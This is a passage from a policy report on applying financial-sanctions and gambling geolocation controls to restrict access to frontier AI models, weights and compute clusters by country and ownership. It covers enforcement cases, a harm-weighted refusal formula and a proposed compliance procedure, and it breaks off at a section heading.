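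Checking every session fails if the filter has gaps, as it did at Interactive Brokers. A software bug let through some customers in Iran, Cuba and Syria. The list of blocked IP addresses also omitted Crimea until May 2019 and Sevastopol, one of Crimea's main cities, until June 2021. More than 200 customers made nearly 12,000 transactions from these places. The great majority had given a home address in a permitted country, so checking their documents would not have caught them.

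Staff made mistakes as well. Interactive Brokers' screening system correctly flagged one blocked person within days, but an employee dismissed the alert as a false positive. The system flagged another on about 12 June 2019, but the alerts team was understaffed and had no clear way to prioritise cases. That customer's account stayed open for more than a month, during which the customer moved $339,000. The broker settled this and several other kinds of violation for $11.8 million.

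TradeStation, a Florida broker, had two filters, but neither worked for its mobile app for almost a year. OFAC (2026) traces the second filter's failure to new software in 2018, which passed users' requests through a TradeStation server. As a result, the filter checked the server's American IP address instead of the user's. The first filter worked until June 2021, when an employee turned it off to install an update and forgot to turn it back on.

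TradeStation had a tool that simulated logins from embargoed places, but the firm's internet and cloud providers blocked the simulated attempts before they reached its own systems. The firm abandoned the tool in November 2021 without replacing it. Its subscription to a daily report of blocked attempts also lapsed, and the compliance staff did nothing about the missing reports for over eight months. Customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4.4 million. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the trades and paid a $1.1 million penalty.

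Exodus makes wallet software that connects users to outside exchanges. One of these exchanges began blocking Iranian IP addresses in 2018, and users in Iran began complaining to Exodus's support staff. OFAC (2025) describes 12 occasions on which the staff told users that the block was due to American law and then recommended hiding their location. Exodus's own terms of use barred Iran, but the company hadn't trained its staff on them. It settled for $3.1 million, of which it may spend $630,000 on better controls.

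By far the largest case is Binance, a Cayman Islands exchange that matched buyers and sellers automatically. An American could end up trading with someone in Iran without either of them knowing, and by pairing them, Binance caused the American to break sanctions. OFAC (2023) counted 1,667,153 apparent violations between August 2017 and October 2022, and wrote that Binance "took steps to project an image of compliance".

 

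Binance had told American regulators that it no longer served US customers, but more than a million of them used its main site, according to IFI's *Binance Settles with Regulators* (2024). It never checked the identities of many of its users. The CFTC alleged in March 2023 that Binance's staff had also helped valuable American customers disguise their locations. Binance's penalties included $968.6 million to OFAC and $3.4 billion to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency (U.S. Treasury (2023)). Binance also agreed with the CFTC to pay $2.7 billion.

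According to its notices, OFAC starts with a smaller penalty, half the value of the transactions, if a firm reports its own violations and the case isn't egregious. If the violations are egregious and the firm did not report them, OFAC starts with the legal maximum. It then adjusts the figure for how careful the firm was, how much it cooperated and what it did to fix the problem.

| Firm | Apparent violations | Starting figure | Settlement | Settlement as a share of the starting figure |
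| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kraken | 826 | $840,289 | $362,159 | 43% |
| Interactive Brokers | 12,367 | $60,130,059 | $11,832,136 | 20% |
| Exodus | 254 | $4,774,400 | $3,103,360 | 65% |
| TradeStation | 481 | $2,221,322 | $1,110,661 | 50% |

Interactive Brokers got the largest reduction, although its problems lasted at least eight years. It had searched its own records without a request from OFAC, and it told OFAC that it had spent over $10 million on repairs. TradeStation had already received a warning letter about its location filter in 2021. For Exodus, 12 of the 254 violations, the conversations about hiding a location, account for 95% of the starting figure. The number of violations is a poor guide to the penalty. ShapeShift, another virtual currency firm, settled 17,183 violations for $750,000 in September 2025 (DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026)).

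### Orders that arrive through another firm

Many investors send orders to an exchange through a broker's electronic connection, and these orders can pass through in a fraction of a second without any employee seeing them. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, makes the broker responsible for them. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems must check that it comes from an authorised person and account, that the client may trade that security, and that the order is within preset limits on price, size and credit. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

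The rule is relevant because it makes one identifiable firm responsible for each order before it goes through, however many firms have handled it, though it doesn't mention barred countries. A broker can hand some of the regulatory checks to a client that knows the end customer better, but only if that client is also a broker registered in the United States, so an unregistered broker in Singapore or London doesn't qualify. The first broker remains responsible for the checks it hands over.

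Wedbush Securities, a California broker, let trading firms send orders through systems it did not control. Some of these firms had thousands of traders whom Wedbush had not identified, many of them abroad. In 2014, Wedbush admitted breaking the rule and paid $2.44 million.

Pooled accounts make end customers harder to see. A foreign broker can hold a single account at an American firm, called an omnibus account, and trade through it for all its own clients. The American firm sees one customer and a combined stream of orders. American regulators let the firm treat the broker as its customer, and check only the broker's identity, if the firm has no direct dealings with the broker's clients. The firm must still assess the risks of the broker, and sanctions law still applies to everyone in the pool.

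Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that holds securities for banks, paid OFAC $152 million in 2014 over an account in New York that held $2.8 billion in securities for Iran's central bank. When Clearstream stopped serving Iranian clients in 2008, the securities moved to another European bank's account at Clearstream. Iran's central bank still owned them, but there was now another intermediary between it and the American custodian.

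A firm that can't see its end customers can ask the intermediary for their names, or for a promise to keep out customers from barred places. A promise is easier to get but a much weaker safeguard. Interactive Brokers relied on other brokers' assurances that they wouldn't introduce new clients from Crimea. Paxos, a New York company that issued a dollar-linked token with Binance, accepted a statement from Binance's compliance chief in 2019 that the exchange was keeping Americans off its unregulated platform. New York's financial regulator later criticised Paxos for relying on that statement, in a settlement worth $48.5 million (American Banker's *Paxos fined $48.5M over AML and Binance oversight failures*).

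### Reports and examinations

A refused customer can try the next platform, so regulators want to know about refusals and suspicions as well as completed violations. Brokers, banks and money transmitters must file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN when they suspect that a transaction involves crime or an attempt to avoid the law. A broker must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days of noticing the problem, and is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Investigators can compare reports from several firms, each of which may have seen only one odd transaction.

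Firms must report to OFAC within ten business days when they block property or reject a transaction because of sanctions. Since March 2025 they have had to keep their records for ten years, up from five when OFAC wrote its 2021 guidance.

Reports depend on firms' willingness to file them. Binance's former compliance chief told staff that the chief executive's policy was not to report suspicious transactions (IRS). The American exchange Coinbase filed reports, but often late. It was also supposed to know where its customers were, but they could connect through VPNs and Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. Coinbase hired a contractor to review alerts, but the contractor's reviews failed in 73% of a sample of one type of alert. Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's regulator in 2023 (JD Supra).

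Regulators can find such problems through examinations, without waiting for a firm to report itself. The SEC and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, inspect brokers, and New York inspects the virtual currency firms it licenses. Examiners can ask for the written procedures, pull a sample of customer files and check how staff handled particular alerts. After a serious failure, supervision can become almost continuous. Binance had to accept an outside monitor for five years, and the Treasury can use the monitor to inspect its books, records and systems (Reed Smith's *Binance and founder Changpeng Zhao plead guilty*).

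OFAC doesn't run a routine inspection programme of this kind, which is one reason it offers large penalty discounts to firms that disclose their own violations. Kraken, Interactive Brokers and TradeStation all disclosed theirs.

### Do the controls reduce barred trading?

The best evidence that location blocks stop some people comes from two of the failures. In one, Exodus's partner exchange began blocking Iranian addresses, and support staff received an influx of messages from Iranian users who could no longer trade. The block clearly stopped those users, at least until some of them hid their location.

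TradeStation's case gives a rough idea of what happens without working filters. While both filters were broken for its mobile app, customers in embargoed places made about 40 trades a month. A working filter would have stopped those connections, because the customers' IP addresses showed where they were. But OFAC doesn't give a comparable count for the years before, and some of these customers might have disguised their location if the app had blocked them.

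Violations are usually a tiny share of a firm's business. They made up less than 0.0001% of Interactive Brokers' trading volume and, according to National Law Review's *Binance’s Paper Compliance Program Crumples Under OFAC Scrutiny*, less than 0.0028% of Binance's. These percentages are weak evidence of how well the controls worked. Binance's figure is small despite 1.67 million apparent violations because its total volume was enormous. The counts also leave out customers who successfully disguised their location, since investigators relied heavily on IP addresses to find violations.

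A proper test of these controls would compare barred trading before and after firms introduced them, including at firms that never faced enforcement, and would identify barred customers by some means other than the control itself. None of these enforcement notices contains such a comparison. They also don't report how many permitted customers the filters turned away, or how many barred customers moved to another platform.

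## What should happen when a user's location cannot be established?

Location checks are sometimes inconclusive, so a service needs a default. CloudFront, Amazon's system for delivering web content, lets website owners block visitors from chosen countries. If it can't determine a visitor's location, it serves the content, according to AWS's *Restrict the geographic distribution of your content*. Maine requires the opposite for online sports betting. The Maine Gambling Control Unit's *Geolocation and Remote Access* allows companies to accept bets only from people they have "affirmatively located" in the state.

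Whether to allow or block access by default should depend on why the user's location is unknown and how much harm a barred user could do with the model.

### Why the location may be unknown

Sometimes a service has no usable signal of a user's location. The geolocation database may have no entry for a new block of addresses, or the user may have turned off location sharing. Such a user is about as likely to be barred as anyone else on the service.

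Signals can also conflict. The London user's IP address suggests Germany, while her bank card and phone suggest the United Kingdom. A provider should first check whether the conflict matters. If the rule concerns physical presence, she is permitted in either country, so the provider can admit her without knowing which one she is in.

The provider may also detect a VPN or other relay. Barred users have a reason to use relays, so they probably make up a larger share of relay users than of all users.

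A user's apparent location can change during a session because they cross a border, switch from Wi-Fi to a mobile network or turn on a VPN. A jump from London to Singapore in 20 minutes is too fast to be travel, but it could mean that an employer's gateway changed or that two people are sharing an account.

The location service itself can fail. This affects all users at once and is no evidence against any of them.

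Finally, there may be no person to locate, because a company's software can send requests from a rented server when no employee is available to answer questions or show a passport. The provider can still investigate the company that owns the account.

### Possible responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- |
| Admit and log | The public, if a barred user does harm; the provider, if a regulator fines it |
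| Admit to a less capable model | Permitted users, who get weaker answers; the public still bears some risk |
| Ask for a step-up check | Users, in time and privacy; the provider, in fees |
| Hold for human review | Users, who wait; the provider, in staff time |
| Refuse | Permitted users whom the provider wrongly turns away; the provider loses their business |
| Shut the service for everyone | All users, including those with a known location, and the provider |

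Logging lets the provider investigate later and close a barred user's account, provided someone reads the log, but it doesn't stop the user before then.

When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026, it had to switch users to less capable models. According to AM.ee's Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions for Fable 5 users ran on their default model or Opus 4.8, existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and API requests for Fable 5 failed.

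A provider could also give a weaker model to a single user whose location is in doubt. For software that relies on a model, an error is often better than a substitute model, because a program that works well with one model may make mistakes with another. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check which models their systems would fall back on. A weaker model is a safe fallback only if the rule allows barred users to have it. If sanctions forbid any service to the user, providing an older chatbot also violates them.

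Human review is too slow to be the first response on a large service. In the earlier example, a check flagged 28,800 of a million sessions, which would take staff 4,800 hours to review at ten minutes each. It makes more sense to review only the cases that remain unclear after a step-up check.

### What gambling regulators require

American states license online betting separately, so companies have to know which state each player is physically in. Under the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 243.00*, the route a bet's data takes doesn't determine where the player made the bet. By the same reasoning, the London user is in London even though her traffic passes through Frankfurt.

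Maine requires a location check before a player's first bet and again before the next bet if the player's IP address changes. During longer sessions on a fixed connection, the company must check every 20 minutes, or every five minutes if the player is within a mile of the border. On a mobile connection, the interval depends on how soon the player could reach the border at 65 miles per hour, up to a maximum of 20 minutes. A player five miles away would need another check in under five minutes. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards Section 809b7* sets similar intervals.

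If a gambling company briefly can't locate a player on a fixed connection after a successful check, it may try up to five more times within five minutes. Betting must stop if these attempts fail, although the company may let the player finish the current round. A player the company has never located can't bet.

GLI-33, a technical standard for betting systems, has more detail on what counts as a failure. GLI (2026), a company that tests gambling equipment, published a draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 30 June. A regulator can adopt all or part of the standard. The draft lists four kinds of failure:

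- The system has too little location data, or the data are too inaccurate.
- The device's location settings are off, unavailable or unreliable.
- The system detects tampering, a proxy or another sign that the location may be false.
- The device is outside the permitted area.

In all four cases, the system must reject the bet, tell the player that this was because of a location failure, and keep blocking the bet until a later check succeeds. An unknown location therefore has the same immediate effect as a forbidden one, but the company must record the reason for the failure.

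The draft normally lets a player place a paid bet only if a check has succeeded within the previous 20 minutes. It also requires checks when players open an account, make large payments or change sensitive account details. The log must include the time, the result, a player ID without the person's name, and relevant information about the device, app, connection and location.

Under the draft, an IP address can't be the main evidence of location unless the regulator allows it. The system should compare several sources where possible, such as satellite positioning, Wi-Fi and mobile networks. A player may use a VPN only if evidence other than the IP address reliably confirms where they are. The system also has to consider the margin of error, so a player whose estimated position is just inside the border may fail because they could actually be outside it.

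Companies can switch to a backup location service during an outage if the regulator has approved the conditions. They must log each switch and the reason for it. GLI has also added a broader rule requiring parts of a betting system that lose contact with each other to stop the affected operations.

Closing the service to everyone was reasonable in one New Jersey case. A geolocation company checking Hard Rock's betting system found a flaw on 4 July, according to NBC Philadelphia. Hard Rock's players lost access, and a repair was in place the next day. The state regulator found that another company, Gaming Innovation, had not done enough to ensure that its server made the final decision about a player's location. AI providers should also make that decision on their own servers, because users control the app on their devices.

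Gambling rules are a useful precedent for checking physical presence, but not for checking nationality or company ownership. They also depend on the player having a device with a meaningful location, which an automated API client may not have. A provider that restricts access by country can usually check less often than every 20 minutes, since someone in London can't reach China that quickly.

### When to refuse

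A provider can choose between admitting and refusing a user by comparing the expected harm of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the user is barred, L the harm of admitting a barred user, and B the harm of refusing a permitted one. Refusal is the better choice when

p·L > (1 − p)·B

Suppose p is 5% and B is 1. If L is 100, the expected harm of admission is 5 and that of refusal is 0.95, so the provider should refuse. If L is 5, the expected harm of admission falls to 0.25 and that of refusal is still 0.95, so the provider should admit the user.

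Admitting and refusing the user are equally good when p equals B / (B + L). If B is 1, this threshold is about 1% when L is 100 and about 17% when L is 5. A provider could therefore give a user access to an ordinary model but not to one with advanced hacking capabilities.

A step-up check adds a third choice. Let c be its cost, a the share of barred users it wrongly admits, and r the share of permitted users it wrongly refuses, including those who give up. Its expected cost is

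c + p·a·L + (1 − p)·r·B

For example, suppose the check costs 0.1, wrongly admits 10% of barred users and wrongly refuses 5% of permitted ones. With p at 5% and B at 1, the results are:

| Harm of a false admission (L) | Admit | Refuse | Step-up check | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | Admit |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.17 | Step-up check |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 | Step-up check |
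| 1,000 | 50.00 | 0.95 | 5.15 | Refuse |

The check beats both alternatives when L is between about 3.3 and 160. Below that range, the check isn't worth the trouble, and above it, the barred users who pass do too much harm. Accuracy matters a lot near the upper end. If the check admitted 20% of barred users instead of 10%, refusal would be better when L is 100.

The error rates also depend on the rule. If the rule bars users based on ownership, checking phone location would miss almost every barred user who is physically in a permitted country.

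The probability p that a user of unknown location is barred depends on why the location is unknown. When the location service fails for everyone, p is the barred share of all users, perhaps 1%. Admitting users is then clearly better if admitting a barred user is 5 times as harmful as refusing a permitted one (L = 5), and the choice is almost even if it is 100 times as harmful (L = 100). But p may rise during a long outage as barred users learn that the checks aren't working, so an outage plan needs to limit how long users are admitted without them.

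Nobody can measure L precisely for a frontier model, and a provider may not care about all of it. The provider pays fines and loses subscriptions, but other people bear most of the damage from a cyberattack, and wrongly refused users bear the disruption to their work. The formula is most useful for showing which assumptions would change the decision. Whatever the result, a provider can't use it to justify admitting someone whom the law clearly bars.

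### A procedure for a hosted model

The following procedure is for a provider that offers both a frontier model and an older, less risky one. It assumes a rule that bars people in certain countries, as well as companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The time limits are suggestions, not legal requirements.

1. **Open the account.** The provider records the country of the IP address, the country the user declares and, for paying users, the country of the bank card. Business customers also name their ultimate parent, with documents if the account is large. The provider opens the account if all the evidence points to permitted countries, even if they differ.

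2. **Check each session.** The provider's server looks up the address at the start of a session. If it gets no answer, it tries up to five times in five minutes, as in Maine, while the user works with the older model.

3. **Limit access while there is doubt.** A user with 90 days of consistent history in a permitted country keeps the frontier model for up to 72 hours. A new user gets only the older model. The provider refuses immediately if strong evidence places the user in a barred country, and it gives no access during the check if sanctions may apply.

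4. **Ask for better evidence.** An individual can share their device's location, which the app reduces to a country before sending, or show proof of residence. A company supplies ownership records. Software decides simple cases within ten minutes, and staff decide the rest within two working days. If an individual doesn't respond in 14 days, the account stays on the older model.

5. **Check again.** The provider repeats the location check when the IP country changes and at least every 24 hours during a long session. If the country changes while the model is writing, the model finishes its answer before the check. The provider reviews company ownership every year and whenever a customer reports a change. Checking only at sign-up would repeat Kraken's mistake.

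6. **Handle automated clients separately.** If an API account's status becomes doubtful, the provider emails its administrator and allows seven days for a reply, unless there are signs of a barred customer. After that, requests to the frontier model fail with an error that explains the problem. The provider switches them to the older model only if the customer has agreed to this in advance.

7. **Explain refusals and hear appeals.** The user learns the reason and what evidence would help, and has 30 days to appeal. A different employee decides the appeal within five working days. If the user wins, the provider records the explanation so that the same harmless signal doesn't cause another refusal.

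8. **Delete what is no longer necessary.** The provider keeps the country, the reason for doubt, the type of evidence, the decision and the date for a year. It doesn't store coordinates, and it deletes identity documents when the time for an appeal ends or the appeal is over. Records that sanctions law covers need ten years.

9. **Prepare for an outage.** The provider switches to a second location database and logs the time and reason. If both databases fail, users who passed a check in the previous 24 hours keep the frontier model for another 24 hours. Other existing users get the older model, and new accounts wait. After 24 hours, everyone uses the older model until the checks work again.

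Under this procedure, the London user would pass the location check, but the provider would refuse an account in her employer's name because the employer's parent company is based in Beijing. The provider can make both decisions without knowing exactly where she is.

The outage plan works only if the law allows some access without a new check. If a rule required new proof of nationality from every user, the provider might again have to close the frontier model to everyone. The second database should draw on different sources from the first.

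### Weights and cluster contracts

Before sending model weights, the provider should resolve any doubt about the user's location. It can't offer 72 hours of temporary access, because it can't recall the file. If the location service is down, the provider should postpone the download. Delaying a permitted customer by a few days is better than allowing a mistaken download, which could do harm for years.

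A more thorough check is therefore worthwhile. If L is 1,000 for a dangerous model's weights, the step-up check in the table has an expected loss of 5.15, compared with 0.95 for refusal. A slower check that adds 0.3 to the loss but wrongly admits only 1% of barred applicants has a total expected loss of 0.85 at the same false-refusal rate, slightly better than refusal.

A data centre operator can resolve doubts about a customer before signing a contract for a large computing cluster. It should decline the contract if important facts about the customer's owners, users or resale plans remain unclear, since BIS treats missing customer information as a warning sign.

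The contract should also say what happens if doubts arise later. For example, the data centre could save the customer's work, pause the training run and stop large outgoing transfers while the customer has ten days to answer. At the price assumed earlier, $2 per chip-hour, pausing 760 H100s for ten days would waste about $365,000 of computing time. The parties should agree in advance that the customer pays for this if it withheld information and the data centre pays if its own check was wrong. Otherwise, the data centre may hesitate to pause a run it has good reason to suspect.

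### Does refusal punish the wrong people?

Refusing every user whose location is unknown would mostly hurt permitted users. If 5% of users with unknown locations are barred, a provider that refuses 1,000 of them turns away 950 permitted people to stop 50 barred ones. Refusal would especially affect people who use privacy tools, travel often or lack documents. A journalist may hide her location for safety, and a refugee may have no valid passport.

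The best argument for refusal is that a lenient default will lead more barred users to hide their location. Suppose a service has 38,000 permitted users with VPNs and 2,000 barred ones, so 5% of its VPN users are barred. If the service always admits VPN users, another 6,000 barred people might start using VPNs. The barred share would then rise to about 17%, enough to favour refusal even when L is only 5.

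But this argument supports some consequence for an unknown location, which need not be refusal. With the error rates in the table, a step-up check still beats both alternatives at 17%. It also gives the 38,000 permitted users a way to keep their access.

The check requires people who use privacy tools to give up some privacy. Under GLI's draft, a player may use a VPN if other evidence confirms their location, but they must then reveal the location that the VPN was hiding. An AI provider can limit this loss of privacy by asking only for a country and deleting the evidence quickly, though users still have to trust the provider to do that. Some people will reasonably refuse, and they should at least be able to use the older model where the law permits it.

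Travellers are easier to accommodate. Someone visiting a permitted country should need only a quick new check. If the rule is about physical presence, the provider is right to refuse someone visiting a barred country, but it should restore access when they leave, without making them open a new account.

People without documents need another way to prove where they live, such as a letter from a school, employer or aid organisation. In gambling regulation, GLI's draft lets a company respond to a failed automatic identity check by examining an identity document, verifying the registration details manually or using another method that the regulator approves. Manual checks are slower and more vulnerable to fraud, so a provider may decide not to accept them for its most dangerous model. It would then refuse some permitted people because they are poor or displaced, and it should weigh those refusals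 when deciding whether the restriction is worthwhile.

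## How far do financial controls carry over to AI models and training clusters?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed that companies renting out computing power check large AI customers much as banks check theirs. Most of these proposals do not cover hosted chatbots or downloadable weights.

### What the proposals borrow

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) works out the details of an idea Microsoft had already suggested. The scheme covers customers whose total use passes a threshold, initially set at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. A provider can work out the total from the chip-hours it bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider gets a warning when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cuts off anyone who reaches 100% without passing the checks.

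The customer has to name its directors and its beneficial owners, defined in the US as individuals who hold at least 25% or have substantial control. It also has to state its purpose and give details of anyone it sublets the chips to. The provider reports customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because their funding is unclear or they have strong ties to a country of concern. An IP address in such a country is one warning sign among many. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers and wanted a licence requirement only for organisations on the Entity List.

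*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. A provider would use billing and technical data to estimate how much computing power a customer had used and to infer whether the customer was training or running a model. If the customer broke the rules, the provider could stop the work. The proposal doesn't cover companies that only sell access to finished models.

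Later proposals are stricter or add oversight of the companies doing the checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they haven't verified, and that regulators inspect the providers' customer records and usage logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar checks for high-risk chip sales. The exporter would collect the buyer's ownership structure, screen it with commercial software and send BIS a signed form. Accredited auditors would confirm that the checks took place, and BIS would compare the forms with shipment records to find buyers with no form on file.

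*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to verify an international halt to some AI research. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to find chip rentals and stationing full-time auditors inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

### Six conditions

Financial controls work as well as they do because of six conditions. Customers reach the market through a firm that can lose its licence. They keep accounts with that firm, so it can check them again if it missed something at first. The firm records every transaction and can freeze assets. A supervisor examines the firm's files, and the penalties can exceed what the firm gains by ignoring a problem.

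| Condition | Hosted access | Weights | Large cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing account | Yes, but a barred user can open another | No, one download is enough | Yes, usually under a long contract |
| Licensed intermediary | No | No | No, though foreign data centres may need export licences for their chips |
| Record of every transaction | Requests, but often not the person behind a reseller | Official downloads only | Chip-hours and payments, but usually not the work itself |
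| Power to freeze or reverse | The provider can stop the next request but not recall an answer | None after the first copy leaves | The data centre can stop a run but not recall weights already copied out |
| Supervisor who examines the firm | None for country rules | None for country rules | BIS inspects some sites |
| Penalties large enough to matter | Yes under sanctions law, but otherwise mostly account closure | Weak against an unknown leaker | Yes under export law, if someone detects the breach |

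The most general problem is that AI lacks the licences and supervisors that financial controls rely on. A broker that fails its examinations can lose its registration and therefore its business, while an American company needs no licence to sell access to a chatbot. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing large compute providers, as governments license operators of critical infrastructure. They also point out that some providers have close financial ties to the AI developers they would have to police, such as Amazon's to Anthropic, so both may gain if the provider overlooks a breach.

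BIS would need more capacity to supervise data centres. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up.

To deter violations, penalties have to be likely as well as large. Egan and Heim note that American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Export law allows civil penalties of up to twice a transaction's value, so illegally exporting 2,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each could cost $120 million. If the exporter expects to make $10 million from the sale, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of paying it is above about 8%.

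### Hosted access as a brokerage account

A user's request passes through the AI provider's systems before the user gets an answer, much as an order passes through a broker's systems before it reaches an exchange. The provider can therefore check the account before answering, limit its use and close it later. Closing an AI account differs from freezing a bank account, where the bank still holds the customer's money. The AI provider holds at most some unused credit, and the user keeps every answer already received.

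Many small permitted uses can also add up to a harmful one. Banks call it structuring when a customer splits a large cash deposit to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A bank can add up one customer's deposits for the day, but an AI provider often can't tell which accounts belong together. Suppose a barred company needs 10 million answers to train a rival model. If 500 accounts each collected 1,000 answers a day, they would finish in 20 days, and none would look unusual for business software. Checking each account's country does little if all 500 appear to be in permitted countries. The provider has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, timing or similar prompts.

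Watching for unusually heavy use may not be enough either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that intensive use of a model to find vulnerabilities in code will stand out from ordinary heavy use. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

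Brokerage controls therefore carry over best to users who need continued access, such as a barred company that wants its engineers to use Claude every day. They are much weaker against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

### Weights as a bearer asset

Model weights are more like bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. Owners could pass these shares on without telling the company, which made them useful for hiding ownership. Britain abolished them in 2015 and made holders exchange them for registered shares.

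A developer can't do the same with a leaked file, because the file works without an entry in any register. Weights are also harder to control than bearer shares because they can be copied. Someone who steals a share certificate has only one, and the owner knows it is gone, whereas someone who copies weights can make a thousand more copies and the developer may not notice.

Before countries abolished bearer shares, some required owners to leave them with a custodian, who recorded each change of owner. The nearest equivalent for model weights is for the developer to keep them on servers it controls and offer hosted access instead of downloads. Identity checks before the first download can still delay a leak, but yearly reviews, transaction monitoring and account freezes have almost no effect after the download.

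### Clusters and their few customers

Renting a large cluster is more like taking out a large commercial loan, because the provider can investigate the customer before signing. Egan and Heim note that a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with sales staff anyway, partly because the provider wants to be sure of getting paid.

Customers can fake many of the details they give, including IP addresses, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible to falsify the technical data behind a bill, such as the number of chips and hours used. The provider can use these data to decide which customers deserve a full ownership check, although the data don't show who owns the customer. An audit can then compare the contract, the payments and the actual use. An IP address adds very little to these checks, since an engineer in Beijing can manage a cluster through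 an office in Singapore.

### Reasonable precautions or strict liability?

American securities regulators generally protect a foreign seller that took reasonable precautions, while sanctions regulators can penalise a firm for a violation even if it took such precautions. An AI rule could copy either approach, and export law has examples of both. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power depends on what a supplier knows. BIS's stricter Affiliates Rule, issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions on listed organisations to companies in which they own at least 50%. According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025), a supplier could break that rule without knowing who owned its customer, and its knowledge affected only the penalty. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with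 China, after it had been in force for only six weeks.

Strict liability makes more sense for dangerous weights and large clusters than for ordinary hosted access. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions, a fairly good check admitted 1,000 that should have been blocked. If the provider were liable for each one, it would probably refuse permitted users who looked even slightly suspicious. A data centre with 20 large customers can investigate each one until it is satisfied.

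For ordinary hosted models, reasonable precautions look like the better standard, but someone has to judge whether the precautions were reasonable. Financial examiners sample a broker's files, but nobody routinely does the same for an AI company's country checks. A provider could publish an excellent policy and ignore it, as Binance did.

Private auditors could fill part of this gap. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain products be required to hire auditors whom BIS accredits and oversees. Under a similar system for AI, a provider could lose its protection if an auditor found that it didn't follow its own procedures. Auditors have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them, so BIS would have to test their work, perhaps by repeating a sample of audits itself.

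### Should a provider answer for its resellers' customers?

An American broker is responsible for every order it sends to an exchange, including orders from another firm's clients. A similar rule for AI would make the company that runs the model responsible for every request it processes, including requests from its resellers' customers. Anthropic would be responsible for requests through its own API, and Amazon for requests through Bedrock.

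Such a rule could work through customer codes. The reseller would check each customer and attach a fixed code to all of that customer's requests, along with the countries of the customer and its ultimate parent. The provider's server would reject requests without a code and add up how much each customer used. If the London user's employer bought Claude through a small software company, the employer's requests would list China as the parent's country, provided the software company had checked.

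The broker's rule lets brokers delegate checks only to other registered brokers. This part of the rule has no equivalent for AI yet, because regulators don't register AI resellers. Without registration, a provider that delegated its checks to a reseller would be relying on the reseller's promise. Paxos relied on such a promise, with bad results.

The reseller's strongest objection is that handing over its customer list could lose it those customers, because Anthropic also sells Claude directly to the kinds of business that resellers serve. Using codes instead of names largely addresses this, since the reseller keeps the names and an outside auditor matches a sample of codes to real companies. The auditor also has to check whether several customers share a code or one customer has several.

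Small resellers would still find the checks expensive. The provider could require codes only for its most capable models. For older models, it could treat the reseller as its only customer, as American firms may do with some pooled brokerage accounts.

### How much ownership should count?

Financial rules set one ownership threshold for identifying a company's owners and a higher one for refusing its business. American banks generally identify individuals who own at least 25% of a company, while OFAC blocks a company if blocked persons together own at least 50% of it. If an AI rule used only the 25% threshold, providers would have to refuse many firms with minority Chinese investors. If it used only the 50% threshold, they would learn too little about who owns their customers.

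Suppose five Chinese investors each own 20% of a Singapore company. None reaches the 25% threshold for identifying owners, so the provider might identify only the person who runs the company, even though Chinese investors own all of it. The provider should therefore ask for the combined share held by investors from each restricted country, as well as the names of large owners.

BIS now goes further and expects suppliers and foreign data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from China and the other listed places, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Taken literally, this includes a 1% stake. A small stake doesn't by itself mean a rental needs a licence, but someone still has to find and record it.

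Applying financial-style controls to AI could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect far lower costs for AI because only a few customers would cross their threshold. Their reasoning is convincing for clusters, but not for an API with hundreds of thousands of business accounts, because the provider can afford full ownership checks only for the largest accounts and the riskiest models.

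Regulators can also avoid making firms repeat work. *Provable Compliance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to verify a company's owners again every time it opened another account. Banks still verify them the first time and update the information when the risk changes. AI providers could likewise verify a customer's owners once, then check again when the customer reports a sale or suddenly wants ten times as many chips.

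An exporter that could not establish who owned a customer had to apply for a licence under the Affiliates Rule, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). That is a sensible default for a cluster, where the customer can wait, but BIS could hardly process licence applications for thousands of small API accounts.

### Should providers share their suspicions?

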